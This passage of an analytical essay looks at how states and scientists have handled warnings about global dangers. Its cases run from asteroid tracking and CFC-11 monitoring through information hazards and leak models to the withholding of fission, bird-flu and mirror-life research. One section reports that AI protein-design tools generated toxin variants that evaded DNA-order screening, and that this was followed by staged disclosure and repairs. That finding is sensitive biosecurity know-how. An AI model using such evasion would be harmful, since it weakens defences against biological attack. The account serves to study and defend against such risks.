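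In 2004, before either international body existed, the asteroid Apophis briefly had an estimated impact probability of 2.7 per cent. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes the community that faced 2024 YR4 as much more structured and better prepared than in 2004. The director of the UN's space office called the 2024 YR4 episode the "first real-time test of our planetary defence protocols", as quoted in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*.

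The test covered the warning much better than the response. The asteroid also met SMPAG's own threshold for action, but SMPAG decided on 31 January that it was too early to act, and on 5 February that it was premature to recommend missions. It planned to decide in late April or May, when astronomers would have gathered as much data as they could. Waiting was sensible, given how such estimates usually behave, but it could have ruled out the best plan even with almost eight years' warning. NASA engineers later worked out that a spacecraft would ideally have left in December 2025 to study the asteroid before it passed Earth again in 2028. A decision in May would have left about seven months, and the engineer who led the analysis said that nobody can yet build and launch such a mission so quickly.

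Nobody had a reason to hide the asteroid, because no country had caused the danger, so nobody would be blamed or punished for reporting it, and no country could use it as a weapon. Hiding it would hardly have worked anyway, because observatories send their measurements to a public database from which other centres can calculate the orbit. Scientists from Russia and China attended the February meeting alongside Americans and Europeans. NASA did leave a precise map of the possible impact zone out of its notices, because it thought the map would mislead people while the chance of impact was so small. A newspaper altered an amateur's map to show several more countries at risk, which suggests the worry was reasonable.

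Conflicts of interest would have appeared if the probability of impact had kept rising. A deflection that only partly worked could move the impact point from one country to another, and governments would have had to agree on who should take that risk. The episode ended before they had to make that decision. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that new observations in February 2026 also ruled out a remaining 4 per cent chance that the asteroid would strike the Moon.

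### The missing CFC-11

States that had promised to stop making CFCs had a reason to hide new production. CFC-11 is cheap and good for making insulating foam, but the Montreal Protocol had banned its production worldwide from 2010. The protocol relies mainly on countries' own reports, which had shown almost no production since 2006.

Atmospheric measurements provide a check on those reports. Emissions in a year must equal the change in the amount of gas in the air plus the amount that sunlight destroys. In round numbers, if the air holds 5.5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year, a yearly fall of 50,000 tonnes means that emissions are still 50,000 tonnes a year. Most of that would be leaking from old foam and refrigerators. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 65,000 tonnes.

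In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported a change of about this size. After 2012, emissions had risen by roughly 13 thousand tonnes a year, or a quarter. That summer, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

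The parties to the protocol asked its standing scientific and technical panels to investigate. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. The parties managed this without a formal finding that China had broken the treaty.

This is the best example of a standing arrangement restoring compliance with a burdensome restriction, although several things made it easier. The offenders were private firms breaking Chinese law, so the government could act against them without admitting to a policy of cheating. Legal substitutes existed, and nobody gained a military advantage from the gas. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, and a similar source far from any monitoring station might have been impossible to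 locate. The rest of the rise still has no confirmed source.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The 1986 notification convention faced its largest test at Fukushima in March 2011. Japan gave the IAEA information on the first day, a great improvement on the Soviet silence after Chernobyl. But details came so slowly that the agency's director-general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more. In April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Under the convention, the country that has the accident is the first to judge whether a release matters enough abroad to report. Japan also received substantial foreign help without invoking the companion convention on assistance.

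The convention had less effect in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members whether they knew of an accident, and none reported one. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) drew on more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the source was probably the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russia denied it. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a lawyer could argue that the duty to notify never arose. Fallout makes a large release hard to conceal, but a government that says nothing about a smaller one has so far faced no penalty.

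### A promise of help that nobody has used

Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention commits its members to assist any member that asks for help, if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed that country to danger. No country has invoked the article since the convention took effect in 1975. The simplest explanation is that no country has publicly claimed to be the victim of a biological attack by another state on a scale that required foreign help, so the lack of use is not evidence that the article is faulty.

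However, the article would probably be slow to trigger. The Council would have to agree that an attack had taken place and that it resulted from a violation, and doctors might need weeks to tell an attack from a natural outbreak. Any permanent member could veto the decision, including one that had carried out the attack. In 2022 Russia used a neighbouring article to demand an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for it, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Even if the Council agreed, the article does not say who would send what. Members have discussed procedures and a database of available help for years. In practice, an affected country would probably turn first to its allies and WHO, which could help without first establishing who was to blame.

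A state that needs help may itself have broken the agreement. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, but asking for help would have meant admitting to a forbidden programme, and the government blamed tainted meat.

### Allies in wartime

These cases are too few and too different to give a rate at which states keep their promises, but military alliances provide many more cases. An early estimate by Alan Sabrosky suggested that allies had fought alongside each other in only about 27 per cent of the wars where the question arose. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell objected that many treaties had not required the ally to fight in those wars. Some covered only a named enemy or region, and others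 promised only neutrality. They compared each state's conduct with what it had promised and found that states had honoured about three quarters of their commitments.

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) found a much lower fulfilment rate of about 50 per cent overall, with 66 per cent before 1945 and only 22 per cent afterwards. The studies differ mainly in the period they cover. Leeds and her colleagues stopped in 1944, while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann continued to 2003 and used a later version of the dataset. Their averages imply that roughly a third of their cases came from the later period.

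Wars are a biased sample of alliances, so they don't show that states have become three times less honest. An aggressor who expects the allies to fight will often not attack. Alliances that deterred everyone, such as NATO for most of its history, therefore contribute few cases, while those that looked weak contribute many. Nuclear weapons may have strengthened this bias after 1945 by making attacks on the best-protected states so dangerous.

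States would probably keep a duty to notify others of a dangerous technology more often than a promise to fight alongside an ally, because fighting a war is far harder than sending a notification. But allies usually share an enemy, and everyone can see whether their troops turn up. An agreement on a dangerous discovery would have to bind rivals, and a state could break it secretly in a laboratory. The alliance figures therefore cannot predict how such a pact would fare. They are most useful as a lesson in measurement, because researchers studying the same history found that allies kept either a quarter or three quarters of their commitments, depending on whether the researchers read the treaties closely.

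### Cheap duties and costly ones

Detection and shared science worked best in these cases. Astronomers tracked 2024 YR4, chemists detected the CFC-11 emissions, and vaccine developers began work before WHO had declared an emergency. Each group already had instruments, contacts and money, and its members gained from cooperating. Notification worked nearly as well, but mostly where outsiders could find out anyway. China faced questions about the Wuhan outbreak within days because the news was already public. But nobody admitted to the ruthenium release, even after stations across Europe had measured it.

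Governments were much less likely to meet their obligations when doing so meant giving something up for the benefit of foreigners. When their own voters were frightened, states closed their borders against WHO's advice and restricted mask exports. The decline in CFC-11 shows that governments can keep to agreed limits, at least when outsiders can measure a breach, substitutes are available and the government is willing to act against offenders. None of these conditions would hold for a state that had found a way to strike first safely.

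Even the good record on detection may not carry over to a dangerous discovery. Viruses make people ill, CFCs build up in the air and asteroids reflect sunlight, so people in other countries can observe them. A new technique may exist only in a few researchers' notes, in which case other states will learn of it in time only if those researchers or their government tell them.

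## Why a danger may be hard to disclose

Researchers or officials who warn other states about a dangerous technique may spread knowledge of it. Governments will want evidence before they close laboratories or admit inspectors, and the most convincing evidence that a weapon is easy to build is an account of how to build it.

### What a warning gives away

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what people pass on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A demonstration can be enough to spread such an idea; the bombing of Hiroshima showed physicists that a fission bomb would work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. An adversary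 has countless ways of doing harm to consider, so a list of a country's worst weaknesses makes the search easier.

Officials can often deal with a data hazard by leaving out the data. An idea hazard is harder to remove, because a countermeasure may reveal the idea. In the "easy nukes" story, a government could keep the wiring diagram secret, but a treaty restricting glass, metal and batteries would show physicists which materials to investigate.

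A treaty can also create an attention hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start one. Nobody knows whether either programme would have begun anyway, but both cases are reasons for vague wording. A trigger based on effects, like the one in the health regulations, reveals much less than a list of feared techniques.

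Trying to hide a danger clumsily can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Evidence that only a few can see

Carnegie and Carson describe a milder version of this bind, the "disclosure dilemma", in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state that uses intelligence to expose another's wrongdoing may lose its source. When Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders and allowed them to destroy mass graves. Leaving out the sensitive part protects the source but makes the claim less credible, because states have reasons to lie.

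A warning without evidence may not be credible enough to justify drastic action. In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has found a real danger. The rival would certainly issue a warning if it had found one, but if it had not, there is a 10 per cent chance that it would issue a false warning to stop other countries' research. On hearing a warning without evidence, the government should put the chance of a real danger at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34 per cent. That justifies a telephone call, but perhaps not closing an industry. If a few inspectors could study the evidence in private and expose nine false warnings in ten, the chance that a warning which passed inspection was real would be 84 per cent, and nobody else would have learned how to cause the harm.

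Carnegie and Carson recommend a similar arrangement, in which an international organisation receives secrets, checks them and publishes only its conclusions. Almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping members' secrets. After the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal set up procedures for protecting intelligence, American officials gave it material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

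This is encouraging, but the IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, which makes the effect of secrecy hard to isolate. Inspectors can study a satellite photograph of a hidden plant without learning how to build a bomb, but anyone who checks a dangerous recipe has to read it. Governments can also share selectively, so that the organisation examines their rivals but not their friends. Carnegie and Carson stress that such a body must earn a reputation for keeping secrets, which takes time. States would therefore have to create it well before they needed it.

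A warning that everyone believes may still do harm. A government that learned its rival could now safely strike first would have a reason to attack before the rival did. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue more generally that publicising violations can make other states feel more threatened, and that enforcers who understand this choose carefully what to publicise.

### How long a secret lasts

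If each of *n* parties has a chance *p* of leaking a secret, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each party independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one will leak it is about 10 per cent for 5 parties, 64 per cent for 50, and 98 per cent for 193, the number of UN members. If negotiators have to explain how to create the danger to every government before it will sign, that information will probably leak.

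The 2 per cent is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated individual leak rates from three secrets that came out: the American surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and a scandal over forensic work at the FBI. His estimates run from about 4 to about 245 leaks per million people per year. A government would therefore have a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year if between about 80 and 5,000 of its people knew the secret, depending on the rate. The sample of three cases is very small. It also excludes secrets that never came out, which raises the estimates, but Grimes assumed the largest number of insiders for each case, which lowers them.

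Other researchers may also find the technique for themselves. If independent rediscovery occurs at a constant rate *r*, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is

1 − *e*⁻ʳᵗ.

If *r* = 0.5 a year, the probability that secrecy has failed is 39 per cent after one year and 78 per cent after three.

Independent discovery seems to be much less common in ordinary science. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that roughly 2 to 3 per cent of new ideas appear independently within the same year. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that 877 structural biologists guessed on average that a competitor had a 27 per cent chance of publishing their result first, when the true figure was 3 per cent. Scientists with this bias will be too quick to conclude that secrecy is pointless because someone else is about to find the same thing. However, both low figures come from research in which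 the first team published, which gave other teams a reason to stop. If the first team had kept quiet, more of the others would have reached the result.

The two formulas pull in opposite directions. A larger circle is more likely to leak, but it may also prepare a defence sooner, which leaves less time for rediscovery. If *p* is now the chance that a party leaks in a given year, the secret survives for *t* years with probability

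(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ × *e*⁻ʳᵗ.

The table shows the chance that a defence is ready before the secret gets out, for invented preparation times and with *p* fixed at 2 per cent.

| Parties that know | Time to prepare a defence | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 76% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 18 months | 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 15 | 9 months | 77% | 55% | 18% |
| 50 | 6 months | 59% | 47% | 22% |
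| 193 | 5 months | 19% | 16% | 9% |

The best size for the group that knows about a danger grows from 5 parties to 15 and then to 50 as the time before others rediscover it gets shorter. The finder loses little by telling almost nobody when rediscovery is slow, but telling nobody is the worst choice when it is fast.

The same numbers help to decide when to publish. With 15 parties and *r* = 0.5, the secret has about a 6.5 per cent chance of getting out in any given month. Suppose the harm is 100 if it gets out before the public is warned. At first, the expected harm is 60 if the group publishes immediately and 50 if it publishes a month later, with the defence further along. Waiting reduces the harm by 10, but the risk of a leak adds about 3 (6.5 per cent of the difference between 100 and 50), so the group should wait. Later, when another month would only reduce the harm from 20 to 18, the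 risk of a leak adds about 5, so the group should publish.

Some defences need every country to take part. If one unpoliced state is enough for disaster, 15 governments that know of the danger cannot prevent it alone. Other governments could still act without knowing the reason if they had promised beforehand to follow the advice of a panel they trusted. Ad hoc talks can rarely secure action from governments that don't know the reason for it.

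The assumption that leaks are independent is the weakest one here. If all the parties keep the secret in one computer system, and it can leak only through a break-in there, adding parties barely changes the risk. A political crisis could make many officials more likely to talk at the same time. The finder will normally tell its closest allies first, so *p* rises as the group expands to include rivals, who might quietly use the technique rather than leak it. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, points out that the simplest form of his leak model holds only while the number of people who know stays constant. In a growing alliance, that number rises.

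The rediscovery rate also rises as tools become cheaper, and it may be high from the start if a new instrument lets anyone make the same finding. Leaks raise it too, because a rumour that a technique exists gives other researchers a reason to look for it. An official who sees a rumour spreading should therefore prepare to publish sooner than the table implies.

### One optimist is enough

Even if nobody leaks a danger by accident or for gain, a well-meaning person may disclose it because they think the world ought to know. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study situations in which each of several people can act alone for what they believe is the common good. Each estimates the value of acting, and the action happens if the most optimistic person favours it, even if the others don't. Harmful actions therefore tend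 to go ahead, a tendency called the unilateralist's curse.

The mathematics is the same as for leaks, except that *p* is now the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the action would do good. In the paper's example, nobody is selfish and the true value of the action is −1. People's estimates of that value are correct on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of judging the harmful action to be good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty.

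Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium fission might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, and others may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit this disclosure with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

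Comparing their reasoning would help people decide whether to act, but telling others about the discovery may itself be the act in dispute. They can instead set a higher threshold for acting, because they will act alone only if they are the most optimistic. In another version of the model, a person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if two people could act, and above 1 if four could. To set this threshold, people must know how many others could act, which is difficult when everyone is keeping the discovery secret.

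Deferring to a group needs less calculation. In a simulated group of five, a majority vote did nearly as well as if everyone had known the true value. Someone who cannot safely hold a vote can instead imagine how it would go. Deferring to national law is not enough, because the unilateralist's curse then applies to nations, and the most permissive government decides for all of them. This is a strong argument for an international rule about who may release a dangerous finding.

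If every state had to approve a warning, there would be the opposite problem, because the most secretive state could suppress it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse also arises when any one member can block an action, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. Deciding by majority or through a small panel would avoid both problems, though states with dangerous secrets would resist giving up their veto.

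The main objection to deference is that it would have silenced people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most of his cleared colleagues would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders who would feel the effects, and that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. This only partly answers the objection, because outsiders cannot vote on a document without knowing its contents. But Ellsberg leaked evidence of official deception, which the public could use, rather than instructions for making something dangerous. He himself thought that nuclear weapon designs should stay secret.

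### When openness helps the defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He does this to try to explain when computer experts are right to say that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships" is right.

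| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Open-source programmers publish their code because hackers would find the flaws anyway and outsiders can help fix them. An army hides its minefields because a map would help the enemy and the army has little to learn from strangers. Other information would greatly help both attackers and defenders, so the aim is to share it with defenders alone. Many dangerous discoveries are of this kind, including a new pathogen against which a vaccine is possible.

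According to Swire, secrecy suits defenders who can identify one another and have a chain of command to put a defence in place, while openness suits scattered defenders whom nobody can reach privately or give orders to. Governments can easily identify one another but have no common superior, so neither case fully describes them. A pre-agreed arrangement with a secure channel and a duty to act would supply part of the missing chain of command, making a limited disclosure more useful.

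*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) also distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but survivors will walk around it and tell their friends. Hackers can test a firewall thousands of times with little effort, so hidden weaknesses in computer systems rarely stay hidden. Secrecy may fail even against a weapon whose first use is the catastrophe, because the relevant trials take place in the laboratory. If would-be attackers can experiment cheaply without anyone noticing, they can find the technique by trial and error before they attack anybody.

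Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also consider whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and distribute the patch automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against assuming that the lessons of computer security apply to their field.

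They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same result. Each researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This affects what to count in *r*, because a second discovery is a reason to hurry if an attacker makes it but a reason to coordinate if a colleague does. A rule agreed in advance could lower the rate at which findings become public.

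How dangerous a disclosure is also depends on the attackers. Lewis and colleagues note that a few sophisticated adversaries will probably find an easy result anyway, so defenders can share it. If the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy result is risky, because most of them would never have thought of it. For a recipe with several parts, the hardest part to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider these questions before starting work, then disclose in whatever way most favours good actors over bad ones. Publishing avian flu research can help both those who watch for dangerous natural strains and those who might make one.

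### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and, with a journal's approval, withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. When other laboratories received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did work. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure would probably have done more good than harm, since even the worst case was a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

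The toxin case is good evidence for outside checking, but not for publishing everything. The laboratories that found the mistake used samples from the original researchers, so a few independent teams were enough. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for disclosing this result. An error in the toxin research could have left doctors without a treatment for a while, whereas misuse of the mousepox result could have threatened civilisation.

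Secrecy can also slow the defence. By withholding the toxin's sequence, the researchers limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Scientists who do not know about a danger may also create it by accident, which is one reason the Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox result. Tiered disclosure partly addresses these problems. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This brings in more defenders, but only those the organisers already know, so an outsider with the best idea may never hear of the problem.

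Howard Morland, an American journalist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, defended disclosure on grounds of accountability. In 1978 he used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, for an article in the magazine *The Progressive*. He also wanted to test the secrecy law in court, and was confident that the article would do no harm. *The H-Bomb Secret* (1979) argued that secrecy hid the weapons from the American public rather than from foreign spies, and that citizens could not judge a policy if only insiders were allowed to understand it. Morland's *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999) adds that science and democracy both depend on the free flow of information.

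The government obtained an injunction that kept the article out of print for six months. It gave up after a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had made his own reconstruction. The attempt to suppress the article had made rediscovery easier. Hansen's letter cited a weapons report that a researcher had found on an open library shelf during the dispute, and Morland (2005) says he used court documents to correct errors in his own account. The two discoveries were therefore not independent in the way the formula assumes.

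Morland says that knowing how the bomb worked helped campaigners link its parts to the companies that made them, and so drive those contractors out of the business. But the public could have debated the cost, number and safety of the weapons without that knowledge. *A bomb that backfired*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, suggested that he might have done his cause a "monstrous disservice". No one has shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, which requires a fission bomb and a large industry. An easily made weapon would not have these barriers, so the apparent harmlessness of Morland's article gives little reassurance about publishing how to make one.

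Swire's suspicion of official secrecy is harder to dismiss. He argues that government agencies, which face no competition, tend to hide more than is good for society. A state that could safely strike first would also have a military reason for secrecy, and could present that secrecy as concern for public safety. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure that could limit such abuse. A committee with at least one independent safety reviewer and one outside expert would decide whether to withhold a finding and set a date or condition for reviewing that decision. A public log would record the kind of material withheld and the names of those who signed. States could adapt this procedure for their own discoveries, with reviewers from rival countries. But an adversary can learn from even a short log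 entry that there is something worth hiding, and roughly what kind of thing it is.

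## Scientists who withheld or staged dangerous findings

Physicists, virologists and cryptographers have had to decide what to do with findings that might help someone cause great harm. They usually had no agreed rule to follow and often had nobody outside their own circle to turn to. Five cases show what they held back, whom they told and how long the findings stayed secret.

### A request that Joliot refused

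In 1936, Leo Szilard gave his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939, chemists in Berlin published their discovery that neutrons can split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron, and several laboratories had the equipment to find out.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and raised the possibility of not publishing the findings. He had no institution to go through, so he relied on private letters and on cables that friends sent to colleagues in Europe.

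Joliot's group measured the neutrons released by fission and published in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in New York, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. British physicists were willing to cooperate. But Joliot replied in early April that the proposal to delay publication was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The New York papers were then published too. On 22 April the French group reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, German scientists had alerted the education ministry and the army to the possibilities of uranium.

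Szilard's plan needed every capable group to stay silent, so one refusal was enough to end it, consistent with the unilateralist's curse. It is unclear how much silence would have achieved, because German physicists could have made the same measurement, perhaps a few months later.

Secrecy was easier to organise once war had begun. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need far less of the rare form of uranium than most physicists assumed. They sent a memorandum to the British government instead of publishing, and the government set up a committee to pursue the idea. In the United States, which was still neutral, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors that year to send papers on uranium to a review committee before printing them. If the committee thought a paper dangerous, it asked the authors to wait.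 The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so the authors could still claim credit when it appeared, in some cases in 1946. This removed the fear of losing a race to publish, which had been one of the main reasons for refusing Szilard's request.

Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite in 1941 and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce. This is the best-known benefit attributed to withholding nuclear research, but some historians doubt that an American paper would have changed the German choice, because German army scientists knew that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive.

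Stopping publication could also reveal a secret project. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that this must mean a bomb project. Stalin's spies had already obtained British reports on the subject, so Flerov's letter may have made little difference. The Soviet government had known of the work for about four years when the public learned about the bomb in August 1945.

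### Redacted papers and nobody to hold the rest

In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Both teams had American government funding, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* respectively.

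The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. Public health officials and scientists who needed the full text would receive it separately.

But no system existed for delivering it. Somebody would have had to decide which people in which countries qualified, keep the documents safe and take responsibility for leaks. Countries with bird flu outbreaks had supplied viruses for research and expected to share in the benefits under a framework that WHO's members had adopted only months earlier. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get a licence under export controls before he could publish. The findings were no longer fully secret, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta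 in September, and reviewers and colleagues had read the drafts.

WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. They thought the findings would help countries watch for dangerous natural strains, and saw no practical way to set up restricted sharing. Most worked on influenza or in related fields, so their agreement is weak evidence of what security specialists would have advised.

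At the end of March 2012 the American board considered revised papers and new information, some of it classified. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June, about half a year after the board had asked for redaction. The delay gave governments time to think but produced no new defence against the virus. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year, and in March the United States adopted its first general policy on overseeing such research.

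American rules have changed several times since. A new policy replaced the 2024 version on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the American health department's preparedness office. The policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. Researchers who find that their funded work may fall into this category must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. Publication still depends largely on the journals, and the policy encourages them to consider reviewing such papers more strictly.

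### Repairing the checks on DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of known toxins and pathogens before filling it. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat these checks. Such tools can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape and function. Screening software that looks for known sequences may miss the new version.

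Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. Working entirely on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The programs' results differed widely, and some failed to flag many of the variants.

The team treated this as security researchers treat a software flaw, telling American officials, the suppliers of screening programs and an industry consortium of DNA makers before publishing anything. The suppliers then spent months developing and testing repairs. The team posted a first public account in December 2024, about fourteen months after the work began. With the repairs, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function.

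Someone who generated a thousand such variants might still expect about thirty to pass screening. That person would not know which of the thirty worked, and neither did Wittmann's team, because they had deliberately avoided making any toxins. The repairs also protect only against orders placed with companies that screen, and most countries do not legally require screening.

Other researchers needed the sensitive data to check the work and improve the programs. The team gave the data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Applicants must tell IBBIS who they are and why they want the data, and those it approves sign an agreement on use. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is and requires closer checks for more hazardous material. The terms allow it to release material later if the material stops being dangerous.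 Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication.

In 2012 the American board had wanted a very similar arrangement. IBBIS opened in early 2024, after the Microsoft project had begun, but it was ready when the journal needed it. The suppliers also had good reason to cooperate, because the finding exposed a weakness in their products that they could fix with software. An organisation like IBBIS would have more difficulty holding a military secret, because it depends on voluntary trust and no treaty supports it.

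### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form. Life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

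Scientists mentioned the danger of mirror life in public long before they studied it. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1992 letter in *Science* saying that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and a 2010 magazine article noting that it would have no predators. But according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody had assessed the risk thoroughly. A working group did so in 2024. Its members included Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

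In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*. They said that mirror organisms, even those with built-in safeguards, should not be created unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They also released a technical report, 299 pages long according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, and founded a non-profit organisation to continue the work. The group could be open because nobody had a method for making mirror organisms that a reader could copy. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary published at the time, argued that the threat was avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it".

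The main bodies that have considered the question since then agree on the final step:

| Date | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 experts at a summit in Asilomar | Do not create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe |
| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | A precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells |
| February 2026 | WHO | Few foreseeable benefits, and time to act before the risk is real |
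| March 2026 | The UN's scientific advisers | International guardrails well before mirror life is possible |
| July 2026 | The American government | No federal money for creating mirror organisms |

The 2025 positions come from ECOticias, a news site, and the March 2026 advice comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Only the American decision carries a direct penalty. That decision covers federally funded work, and the United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such research, regardless of funding, would require new legislation. The decision also leaves purely computational design largely unrestricted.

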